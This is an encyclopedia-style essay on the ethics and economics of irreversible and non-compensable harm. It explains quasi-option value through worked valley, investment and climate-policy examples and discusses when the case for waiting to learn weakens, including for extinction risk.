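# Irreversible and non-compensable harm in the ethics of catastrophic risk

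## What it means for a harm to be irreversible or beyond compensation

A river floods a town and ruins most of its houses. Ten years later, people live on the same streets in new houses behind a higher levee. In another case, a developer drains a marsh and kills the last members of a frog species. Someone could later restore the marsh, but that would not bring the species back. The flood may well have cost more money and caused more misery. Many people nevertheless think that, because nobody can undo the extinction, it calls for a kind of caution that the flood does not.

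When a decision carries some chance of a very large harm, the usual approach is to weigh that harm by its size and probability. People who argue for stricter treatment often add that the harm is irreversible or non-compensable. A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state within a stated period, except at prohibitive cost. It is non-compensable if nothing given to the victim afterwards could make them as well off as they would have been without the harm. Much of the careful work on these ideas comes from environmental law, economics and ethics, but people now also use the terms in arguments about pandemics and advanced AI.

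A catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms a very large number of people, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have contained, though writers draw that boundary in different places. Because only the second definition requires permanence, it matters a good deal whether permanence has any moral importance in itself.

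### Object, period and cost

A usable definition of irreversible harm has to count some losses as irreversible, but not all of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never have that afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the market goes without the oil it would have received in those years. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that nothing is irreversible if we assume unlimited time, energy and money, because people could then in principle undo the effects of any change.

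To say whether the flood was reversible, we first have to specify which loss we mean. The town regained its housing, but not the particular houses or the people who drowned. The years that families spent in temporary rooms are also gone, in exactly the same way as Jones's afternoon.

Whether a change counts as irreversible depends partly on the period allowed for recovery. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which these terms were important and found that 74.7 percent did not define them. The definitions that do exist conflict. In its fifth assessment report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, defined a changed state as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself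 took. In its sixth, it compared recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead.

If farm runoff spoils a lake in one year and the lake needs thirty years to clear, the damage is irreversible on the older wording but reversible on the newer one if the reader cares about centuries. The loss of a glacier that takes four hundred years to melt and four hundred to regrow is reversible on the older wording but irreversible on the newer one if the reader cares about the next hundred years. Choosing a period therefore partly means choosing whose interests count. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that separate a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also distinguish a categorical use of "irreversible", for changes that nobody could reverse on any time scale. Extinction is one of their examples,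 though they add that so-called de-extinction technologies might in theory reverse even that.

Both of the panel's definitions concern natural recovery, so they leave out the cost of restoration by human effort. Sunstein focuses on that cost and suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, since people can often return developed land to its original state, and can even restore lost forests, but at varying expense. Whether an expense is prohibitive depends on who has to pay it, and Pols and Romijn accordingly define irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for X if its effects will probably last for X's lifetime or longer, if X lacks the means to undo them and cannot acquire those means, and if the effects include the loss of something that X has reason to regard as having no substitute. (They also allow for harmful creations, such as nuclear waste.) The loss of a language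 when its last speaker dies is irreversible for everyone, but a 99-year lease of Tanzanian land to a foreign investor can be irreversible for the smallholders who farm it without being irreversible for Tanzania.

The condition about substitutes fits a little awkwardly with the rest of that definition, because whether a thing has a substitute depends on how people value it, whereas duration and means are more or less matters of fact. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) addressed this mixing of fact and value in *The Concept of Irreversibility*. He separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asked what each sense applies to and whether it purely describes or also partly evaluates. In physics the word is purely descriptive. All processes on the everyday scale are irreversible, and calling the cooling of a cup of tea irreversible does not imply that it is bad. Buhr and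 colleagues conclude that in environmental research "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does.

If "irreversible" already means something like "permanent and bad", an argument that irreversible harms deserve stricter treatment assumes part of what it sets out to prove. It seems safer to use the word descriptively, stating what is changed, for how long, and what it would take to reverse it, and to show separately that the change is a harm. Education, as Pols and Romijn remark, can also change a person irreversibly, and that change is usually an improvement.

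### Lost flexibility and distinctive goods

Sunstein's own way out of the time puzzle is to ask what worries people when they invoke irreversibility. He finds two quite different worries.

One meaning of irreversibility is the loss of flexibility. Someone who must decide before useful information arrives has a reason to avoid steps that she cannot take back. Sunstein gives the example of marriage in a society where divorce is difficult: prospective spouses would do far more to keep their freedom before the wedding than they would if leaving were easy. Regulators who do not know how large or how likely a permanent loss would be are in a similar position, and Sunstein argues that they should be willing to pay an "irreversibility premium" to keep their options open. Economists call the extra value of the reversible choice its quasi-option value. The same reasoning applies whatever is at stake.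 A firm cannot recover the money it spends on an advertising campaign, so it too may have reason to wait for better information.

The other worry concerns goods that are distinctive in kind. Sunstein thinks that when people call the loss of a species of tiger irreversible, they mean that the species is incommensurable with money, and not only that the loss is grave and would be expensive to make up for. People do not value the species and money on the same scale, and nothing else takes the species' place. He says the same of beaches, friendships and children. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as the wild river it replaced, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would still have lost it. *Replacement and irreversibility* (2018) makes a harsher version of this argument against the idea that ecological restoration can morally repair past damage. It draws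 on the Book of Job, in which Job loses his children and has as many again by the end of the story. On the paper's reading, not even God can restore or replace what is gone.

Sunstein uses "incommensurable" to describe *how* people value certain goods, and he is firm that it does not mean "beyond any price". People will pay only a certain amount to protect an endangered species, and they take some precautions for their children but skip others. Calling a good incommensurable does not by itself set a minimum on how much people value it, which is also why the idea gives regulators so little guidance. Sunstein admits that it is difficult to put into practice and that it recommends no particular form of precaution.

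Either flexibility or distinctiveness can be at stake without the other. If biologists already knew everything that anyone would ever learn about the tiger, waiting would bring no new information and would not justify a premium, yet the tiger would be as distinctive as before. Spending the advertising budget is irreversible, but nothing distinctive is lost. Sunstein associates flexibility with climate change and distinctiveness with the extinction of species. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) also applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics and avian flu.

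### Why irreversible and non-compensable are different

Restoration returns the world to how it was before a harm, while full compensation is any payment or benefit that leaves the victim no worse off than if the harm had not happened. Robert Nozick used this standard of full compensation in asking when people may impose risks on one another. The loss of a good can be compensable even if the good has no substitute. Pols and Romijn borrow an example from Humphrey, in which bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water, although bread is no substitute for water. Ordinary speech blurs these ideas, and Sunstein (2018) nearly does too in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, where a loss can be irreparable because nothing will restore the earlier state, or because whatever people can do is not enough.

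Suppose a city grants a permit, a company spends two million dollars on machinery with no other use, and the city then withdraws the permit. The spending is irreversible, but a cheque for the outlay, the interest and the lost profit leaves the company as well off as it would have been with the permit. By contrast, suppose a driver hits a cyclist and breaks her wrist. The wrist heals completely in three months, and the driver pays for the treatment, the lost wages and something for the pain. That harm is reversible and, on any ordinary view, also compensable.

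Death is both irreversible and beyond compensation. Nobody can restore the dead person to life, and nothing given afterwards can benefit her. A payment to her family compensates them only for their own loss.

The remaining combination, a harm that is reversible but beyond compensation, is the hardest to illustrate cleanly. A court imprisons a woman for a crime she did not commit, discovers the error after twenty years and releases her. The harm looks reversible because the court can restore her liberty and her clean record. But few people would say that any sum of money leaves her as well off as twenty years of ordinary life would have.

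The twenty years are gone for good, so in that sense the harm was irreversible all along. But in that sense, as with Jones's tennis, a single night in a police cell is also irreversible, and most people would accept a decent sum for one night. The long sentence must therefore be beyond compensation because of what those years would have held for her and how poorly money replaces it, not merely because time does not return. Whether some enormous sum would be enough is open to dispute, and there is no obvious point between one night and twenty years at which compensation stops being adequate.

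The loss of the frog is plainly irreversible. Whether anyone could compensate for it depends on who the victim is. A naturalist who enjoyed watching the frogs might accept a trip to another marsh as compensation, but the frogs themselves cannot accept compensation of any kind.

### The view that irreversibility is only magnitude

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that irreversibility matters in itself. Sunstein observes that the loss of a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no particular precautions. The same is true of the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife in it. The severity of the loss seems to be what matters, and permanence is relevant because a harm that lasts longer is usually a bigger harm. Air pollution that kills 200 people is worse than air pollution that makes 200 people ill, and calling the deaths irreversible adds nothing to that comparison. Someone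 who has counted every person and every year that a loss affects has already counted its permanence, so adding a stricter rule for irreversible harms would count it twice.

Sunstein presents this as a first impression, then defends flexibility and distinctiveness as better readings. The political theorist Kai Spiekermann (2019) raised a similar doubt in *Irreversible Losses*, a talk at the London School of Economics. People worry about losing the Great Barrier Reef and worry less when someone fills in a local pond, though the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible. He took this to suggest that an account of irreversible loss needs a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations. That comes close to conceding that concern about irreversible loss depends mostly on the value of what is lost.

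However, the wisdom tooth example shows only that irreversibility is not enough to make a loss important, and leaves open whether irreversibility adds something to a loss that is already important. Sunstein says that, on the view he is setting out, irreversibility works as "a kind of amplifier", so it would add almost nothing to a trivial loss. The tooth would therefore look just as trivial whether permanence multiplied the badness of a harm or was merely one part of its size.

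A better test of whether irreversibility matters in itself is to compare two losses of equal size and probability. Suppose one reef dies and recovers after a century, while a smaller reef dies permanently, and the total loss to everyone over all time is the same. A sceptic who thinks only size and probability matter has to be indifferent between them. Anyone who thinks the smaller reef calls for more caution has to explain what else justifies it.

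Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, gives three reasons for trying to avoid some irreversible losses: prudence under uncertainty, the reasons people have to care that certain goods outlast them, and possible duties to future generations. The sceptic can probably account for much of the concern for lasting goods by raising the estimate of the harm. Duties are harder to account for in this way if they bind people regardless of the totals, but Spiekermann calls the theory behind them challenging to spell out. Prudence looks more promising, especially as he presented it in his talk. People alive now do not know what conception of a good life distant generations will choose, and a permanent loss narrows what those generations can choose from. A calculation made once, today, and never revised leaves this out. The sceptic would probably reply that a calculation that allowed for later learning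 would include it.

Pols and Romijn add that irreversible harms often leave a community less able to withstand the next harm. That seems true and important, but it is one more consequence that could be counted in the total harm.

Non-compensability is harder to treat as just part of the total amount of harm, because it also affects what one party may do to another. If exposing people to a risk is permissible only because victims can be paid in full, then it might be wrong to risk a harm that no payment could cover, even when its size and probability are both modest.

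## Why keeping a choice open has value

For a long time, cost-benefit analysts routinely replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average and treated that average as certain, as if nobody would learn anything before the next decision. This shortcut can make a project look better than it is when the project is irreversible and better information is on the way. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry 1974) laid the foundations for correcting it. Arrow and Fisher's example was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for wilderness recreation or open to clear-cut logging.

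### A valley in two periods

A planner has to decide whether to develop a valley now or leave it alone. Developing now yields b more than preservation in the first period. In the second period, development will be worth either 8 more than preservation or 10 less, with equal probability, depending perhaps on whether a plant in the valley turns out to have medical uses. Development can't be undone, but if she leaves the valley alone, she can choose again at the start of the second period.

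Suppose she will learn nothing in the meantime. The second-period advantage of development then averages half of 8 minus half of 10, or −1, so developing now is worth b − 1. If she preserves now, she will face the same average later and preserve again, which is worth 0. She should develop if b exceeds 1.

Now suppose that researchers will tell her the truth before the second period begins. Developing now is still worth b − 1, because the news comes too late to use. But if she waits, she can develop if the news is good and gain 8, or preserve if it is bad and gain 0. Waiting is worth 4 on average, so she should develop now only if b exceeds 5.

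The prospect of new information raises the value of waiting from 0 to 4, and this difference of 4 is the quasi-option value. If b is between 1 and 5, a planner who works only with averages will develop a valley she should have left alone for one more period.

A shorter calculation also gives the figure of 5. Waiting secures the gain of 8 in the good case anyway, so that gain gives the planner no reason to develop now. Developing now adds b but brings an even chance of being stuck with a loss of 10, so she should go ahead only if b is more than half of 10, which is 5.

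The result needs three conditions, which Fisher later set out in a passage that Sunstein quotes: future costs and benefits are uncertain, that uncertainty may shrink over time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. The planner would gain nothing by waiting for news if she already knew which case she was in, and the threshold would fall back to 1 if the news never came.

The case for waiting weakens if development can be reversed. If workers could restore the valley for free at the start of the second period, the planner could develop now, collect b, and restore the valley on bad news. That would be worth b + 4, against 4 for waiting, so any positive b would justify development. If restoration cost 3, she would pay it half the time, so b would have to exceed 1.5. This threshold is half the cost of restoration, up to a cost of 10. Above 10, she would never restore the valley, and the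 threshold stays at 5. In this example, irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the cost of restoration is prohibitive when it exceeds 10.

The example also assumes that the news arrives whether or not the planner develops. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) defend this assumption for typical conservation decisions, since people learn what a wild species is good for by studying it, not by building on its habitat. The case for waiting can be weaker if the news is unreliable or if only development would produce it.

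### The general formula

Let P be the second-period value of a preserved valley and D the second-period value of a developed one, both uncertain today. Write E for the probability-weighted average. The quasi-option value is then

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

In the left-hand term, the planner learns P and D and picks the larger, and we then average the results over the possibilities. In the right-hand term, she picks the larger of the average P and the average D. If we set P at 0 in the valley, the left-hand term is the average of 8 and 0, which is 4, and the right-hand term is the larger of 0 and −1, which is 0.

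This difference is never negative, because a planner who receives news can always ignore it and do what she would have done without it. Free news therefore cannot make her worse off on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions, which applies here because the maximum is a convex function.

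The difference can be zero, however, because waiting has value only if news might change the decision. Suppose development would turn out to be worth either 8 more than preservation or 2 more. The planner is still very uncertain about the second period, but she would develop in both cases, so the news is worth nothing to her.

The derivation does not assume that the planner dislikes risk. Suppose b is 2. Developing now then gives her a total of 10 in the good case and −8 in the bad one, an average of 1. Waiting gives her 8 or 0, an average of 4, so she would wait even if she cared only about averages. By waiting she gives up 2 in the good case and avoids a loss of 8 in the bad one. If she also dislikes risk, she has a further reason to wait, which the average of 4 does not include.

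The name "quasi-option value" marks this difference from option value, an older concept in economics. Option value is the difference between what a person would pay in advance to keep something available and the average benefit she expects from it. It depends on attitudes to risk and, as Fisher notes, can be positive or negative.

### Firms face the same problem

Economists who study business investment arrived at a closely related idea. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed. A firm cannot get its money back from a specialised factory, but it can often wait to see what happens to prices before building one. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory at length in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994).

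Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Someone who uses the option today gives up the chance to see where the share price goes before deciding whether to buy. A firm that builds today likewise gives up the chance to wait for information, and they argue that the firm should count this loss as part of the cost of building.

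*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives an example of how much the chance to wait can matter. A firm can invest in a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. The expected profit is 1, so on the standard rule the firm should invest. But if it can wait one period and learn the outcome first, it will invest only in the good case, where it makes a profit of 3. Its expected profit is then 1.5, before any discount for delay. The firm should wait unless the delay reduces that profit by more than a third.

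A firm that cares only about profit ends up cautious, which supports the previous section's sceptic. On the Arrow–Fisher–Henry account, a calculation that allows for later learning captures prudence about permanent losses if it is done properly.

### What quasi-option value is not

People have misread the concept in several ways, and the valley example helps to distinguish these misreadings. The table shows three possible values of b. The last column gives Dixit and Pindyck's version of option value, which is the best the planner can do if she can wait for news, minus the best she can do if she must choose now or never.

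| b | Value of developing now | Value of waiting for news | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Quasi-option value differs from the net benefit of preservation. The economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused it with the whole advantage of preserving over developing, which can be negative. When b is 6, the quasi-option value is still 4, but developing now is worth 1 more than waiting.

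Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax, an imaginary charge on development that corrects the decision of a planner who has ignored future learning. They agree with Freeman that it is wrong to add it to a project's accounts as a separate benefit of preservation, next to tourism or clean water. In the valley example, a charge of 4 moves such a planner's threshold from 1 to the correct value of 5. But a planner who has already compared b − 1 with 4 has taken the learning into account, and she would count it twice if she added the charge.

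Quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the whole decision. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) separates the two, and Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is what the information would be worth *if* the planner waited. When b is 6, she will develop whatever happens, so in practice the information is worth nothing to her. When b is 2, it improves her result from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Quasi-option value is 4 in both cases, and it is never less than the value of information in the whole decision.

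Fisher mistakenly argued that the environmental and financial versions of option value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. Traeger describes quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that one waits, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure as the net value of waiting, given that one will learn. When b is 2, quasi-option value is 4 and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 3. Either can lead to the right decision if used with its own rule, but readers told that an option is "worth" some amount need to know which quantity the writer means. One OECD manual chapter, for example, uses "quasi-option value" for a quantity that would be 3 here.

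### How large the premium is

In 1989, Fisher and Hanemann worked out a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the Sierra de Manantlán, in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, and breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would bring a benefit, of up to $7 billion.

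On these assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. A planner using averages would develop the land if development had any advantage in the present. But there was some chance that the corn would prove more valuable than the development, which created a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop only if the present advantage exceeds that amount. The quasi-option value is substantial, but it is much smaller than the gap between the two expected future benefits, and a modest present gain could outweigh it.

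Estimates from real decisions are scarce. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect in a survey of only 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year of further learning, equal to more than 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. In this case, the value of waiting to learn counted against an environmental project, because committing to the improvement meant giving up the chance to learn.

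### From valleys to regulation

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns the result into advice for governments, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. He wants regulators to accept that society must give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing an irreversible harm later. A temporary ban, a smaller project or an early safeguard can each preserve that option. Sunstein sees the same idea implicit in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to discuss irreversible commitments of resources before they act.

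In the valley, the planner keeps her options open by doing nothing. Climate change is different because emissions continue unless someone acts, and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and argues that preserving flexibility may require acting before the evidence is complete.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made this case about global warming in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He accepted that people disputed the size of the threat, but argued that emissions released while waiting to learn more would add to a practically irreversible concentration of greenhouse gases. He therefore described modest emissions cuts now as "purchasing an option" to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. The cost could be lower because there would be less gas in the atmosphere, or because early cuts would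 encourage cheaper technology. He thought similar reasoning applied to other catastrophic risks, including those from genetically modified crops.

Sunstein is sympathetic but notes that Posner does not use "option" in quite the technical sense. Posner is mainly concerned that delay makes the problem harder and more expensive to solve, which would be a reason to act early even if nobody expected to learn anything new. Quasi-option value is the additional value of being able to respond to new information. Money spent on cutting emissions may also be impossible to recover, so a full analysis has to count irreversible losses on both sides.

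### The price of an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher stated explicitly that an irreversible act may still be the right one. On their view, irreversibility reduces the expected benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". If developing the valley brings 6 in the first period, the planner should develop it, even though she knows there is an even chance she will regret it and be unable to go back.

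The premium also has a ceiling, which matters for very large harms. In a choice like the valley, quasi-option value equals the smaller of two amounts: the probability-weighted gain from development in the good cases and the probability-weighted loss in the bad ones. In the original example these are 4 and 5, so the quasi-option value is 4. If the bad outcome were a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the planner would need b to exceed 496 if she expected no news and 500 if she did. The quasi-option value would still be 4, so nearly all of her caution would come from the size and probability of the loss.

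The premium matters more when disaster is unlikely. If there is one chance in a thousand of losing 1,000, and otherwise a gain of 8, development has a positive expected value, and a planner who expects to learn nothing more will go ahead for any positive b. If she can learn the outcome before deciding, the quasi-option value is 1, which is the entire expected loss, and she should wait unless b is greater than 1. Because the premium is no larger than the expected loss even here, it cannot justify forbidding the gamble however large b is.

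## When the option argument weakens or reverses

The planner in the valley could rely on news that was always right, and she could still develop the valley after it came. Few real decisions meet both conditions. As these conditions fail, the case for waiting weakens, and in some models the prospect of learning even becomes a reason to take less precaution now.

### Unreliable news and closing windows

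If b stays at 2, developing now is worth 1. Suppose the researchers' test gives the right answer with probability a, whichever case is true. Half the time the result is favourable. If the planner then develops, she gains 8 with probability a and loses 10 with probability 1 − a. If the result is unfavourable, she preserves, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth half of 8a − 10(1 − a), or 9a − 5. This is 4 for a perfect test, as before. Waiting beats developing now only if a is greater than two thirds.

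A test that is right 60 percent of the time makes waiting worth 0.4, so the planner should go ahead without it. If the test's accuracy, a, is below five ninths, she would do better to preserve even after a favourable result, so the test is worth nothing to her even if it is slightly better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the test is perfect, but there is a probability q that the opportunity disappears while she waits, perhaps because a permit lapses. Waiting is worth 4(1 − q) and developing now is worth only 1, so she should wait if q is below three quarters. This means waiting can be the better choice even when the opportunity will probably disappear. If b were 4, developing now would be worth 3, and she should wait only if q were below a quarter. An imperfect test also lowers the threshold. With b at 2 again and a test that is right 80 percent of the time, she should wait only if q is below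 about 55 percent.

If a permit lapses while the planner waits, she is left with nothing, but waiting can also cause harm. Suppose the project is a dam, and with probability q a flood destroys the town below before she decides. The town is worth 20, and without it nobody needs the dam. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − q) − 20q, and she should wait only if q is below one eighth. Losing the town is as irreversible as building the dam, so a rule against irreversible steps does not help her choose. She has to compare the two losses and their probabilities, as do people deciding whether to delay advanced AI.

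### Epstein's condition

In these examples the planner develops the whole valley or none of it. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared people who start with the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their second decision. He showed that if the first choice is all or nothing, and one option fixes everything that follows, expecting to learn more never strengthens the case for that option. When people choose *how much* to do, whether this result holds depends on a further condition.

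Suppose a planner is deciding how much farmland to leave unpaved, and the value of one more unpaved acre will depend on what she later believes about the future. More informative news leaves the average of her possible later beliefs unchanged but spreads them out, because she will more often end up nearly sure one way or the other. If the value of the extra acre, plotted against her belief, curves upward (is convex), this spread raises its average, and she should leave more land unpaved now. If it curves downward (is concave), she should leave less. If the curve is neither convex nor concave, more informative news can be a reason to leave either more or less land unpaved, depending on what the news is.

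In the valley case, the curve bends upward. The planner saves 5 on average by having left the land alone if perfect news is coming, but only 1 if she will learn nothing. These two amounts are the thresholds for b in the original example.

Epstein's farmland example works the same way, because leaving an extra acre unpaved has no later value to a planner who would pave it anyway. The more she expects to learn, the less she should pave now. But if the extra information only distinguishes between cases in which she would do the same thing, it doesn't affect today's decision.

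The prospect of better information can also reduce saving. In another of Epstein's examples, a person divides her wealth among three periods, and before the second she learns something about the return on her investments. Expecting better information gives her a reason to save more, because she can't recover money she has already spent. But it also improves her prospects, which gives her a reason to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on her coefficient of relative risk aversion, which in this model also measures how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. She saves more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

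*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a simpler test. The prospect of learning favours flexibility if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. In the valley, news is worth 4 to a planner who has kept her options open and nothing to one who has already developed. Larger savings give a saver more flexibility, but if her coefficient is above 1, they also reduce the gain in well-being she gets from better news.

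### Greenhouse gases and sunk capital

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described how irreversible climate damage and irreversible investment in pollution control have opposite effects on climate policy. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the damage turns out to be small and the investment is wasted. In one version of his model, society must control at least as much pollution in the next period as it does now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, report that this constraint makes precautionary policies non-optimal in that version.

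Both rapid emissions cuts and delay can waste capital. In a passage that Gollier and colleagues quote, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warned in 1995 that rapid cuts might needlessly force the early retirement of equipment, while delay might require faster cuts later and force early retirement then.

Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not settle whether expecting to learn more calls for larger or smaller emissions cuts now. In a working paper of the same title, they also adapted an empirical climate model to include learning. In this model, for most parameter values, a government that expected better information should cut emissions less now than one that expected none. Many economists had concluded the opposite from the work of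 Arrow and Fisher and of Henry.

Part of the explanation is that today's decision about the valley matters later only because it limits what the planner can choose, while today's emissions also add to later damage, whatever anyone chooses then. Gollier and colleagues studied this second effect using a good that people consume in two periods and that may prove toxic in proportion to the accumulated amount. They asked whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect scientists to learn more before the second.

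Better information has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. It lets them adjust their later consumption, which makes them better off on average and less worried about the future, so they consume more now. But these adjustments also make their later exposure to the risk more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. If v is the well-being a person gets from consumption, her absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and her absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies more precaution only if P is greater than 2A. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1 to meet this condition, the same dividing line as in the savings example. They report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

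They then added irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so that people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. In a numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, they compared no information with a signal that would move the odds from even to 70–30. The signal cut optimal first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With a coefficient of 2 and no constraint, learning raised first-period consumption. With the constraint, slightly better information lowered consumption at some levels of learning and raised it at others.

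Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the option argument is less fragile than this suggests, because conditions like this one are sufficient but not necessary for learning to support precaution. Some of the disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Gollier and colleagues wanted to know when learning supports precaution whatever form the better information takes, while Narain and colleagues point out that learning can support precaution in particular cases without a guarantee that it always will.

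Narain and colleagues also regard the savings example as a somewhat special exception, since analysts usually just add up an investment's discounted benefits over time. In their simulations of it, the exception arose because the saver was reluctant to shift consumption between periods, not because she was averse to risk. This seems a fair defence of the option argument for a project like the valley. It is less convincing for climate policy, where the losses may be large enough that it matters a good deal which generation bears them.

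Sunk capital and long-lasting gases need not affect optimal policy equally. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. In their model, longer-lasting gases justify lower emissions, but optimal investment is the same whether or not people can turn pollution-control equipment back into consumption. Because nobody in the model can act on new information, the extra caution comes only from the greater total harm that longer-lasting gases do, not from quasi-option value.

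There may be no general answer about which side should prevail. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr found that the decision to invest in cutting emissions depends on both the type and the level of uncertainty, and that small uncertainty produces no simple irreversibility effect. How much is lost by waiting also matters. Sunstein cites a 2000 calculation by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that delaying emissions cuts by ten years would lose very little, though he says that fewer people each year favor waiting for clearer evidence.

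### When only action produces the news

Epstein assumed that information arrives as time passes. Suppose instead that the only way to learn whether the valley is worth developing is to develop it, by which point the decision can't be reversed. The planner then learns nothing by waiting, so her threshold for b falls from 5 back to 1, and with b at 2 she should develop now.

A trial may let her use it. Suppose she can develop a tenth of the valley, with a tenth of the usual effects, and learn the truth about the rest. She collects 0.2 in the first period. In the good case she then develops the rest and gains 8 from the whole valley, while in the bad case she takes a permanent loss of 1. The trial is worth 3.7 on average, far better than developing everything or leaving the valley alone. Developing everything at once would be better only if b were above 5, the same threshold as when the news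 arrived without a trial. Because the trial is itself irreversible, a planner who refused every irreversible step would never run it.

Precaution can itself produce information. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* considers people who doubt that human emissions cause warming and want to know the cause before they act. Cutting emissions would help reveal the cause. Raising emissions would also be informative, but the paper treats that option as inferior because it is irreversible. In some cases, sceptics should even argue for lower emissions than believers do.

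Trials are useful only if a bad result is tolerable and the lesson carries over to the full project. If the water supply fails only when more than half of the valley is cleared, the planner will learn nothing about the most important danger by clearing a tenth.

### Extinction as the limiting case

Nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it, so people can learn about the risk only from earlier evidence, such as smaller accidents, experiments and theory.

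Narain and Fisher modelled a climate catastrophe with a similar feature. It drives well-being to zero forever, and nobody can adjust emissions or investment afterwards. People in the model can learn only whether the catastrophe has happened, so Narain and Fisher conclude that delaying an irreversible decision has no option value. They were not writing about human extinction, but their reasoning also applies to it, since waiting to see whether the disaster happens is useless. An early warning would be useful if it were reliable enough to act on.

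When a disaster is rare, a test for it may have to be very accurate to be worth anything. In the earlier gamble, development had one chance in a thousand of losing 1,000 and otherwise gained 8, and perfect news was worth 1. Suppose a test is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not development would lead to the loss. A planner who follows it avoids nine tenths of the expected loss of 1, but false alarms make her give up about a tenth of the gain of 8, so the test is worth only about 0.1. If it is right less than about 89 percent of the time, it is worth nothing.

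If the possible loss rises to a million and the odds stay the same, the expected loss is 1,000, so the planner will refuse the gamble when she expects no news. After a favourable result from the 90 percent test, the expected loss is still about 111, so she will refuse again. Waiting for this test therefore has zero quasi-option value, although the possible loss is a thousand times larger than before. Perfect news would be worth just under 8, because it could only let her collect the gain safely.

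Option value does help explain why that disaster is so large. If humanity survives, later people will keep learning and changing their plans, and the value of survival includes what they gain by doing so. An analyst who values the future as if people had to follow one fixed plan will underestimate what extinction would destroy. This seems to be option value's most important contribution to the case against extinction, but it only increases the estimated loss and gives no separate reason for a stricter rule.

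The option argument also cannot fully explain why people find extinction special. Even if humanity had nothing left to learn, extinction would still kill everyone alive and prevent all the lives that might have followed, and few people would consider that an ordinary loss.

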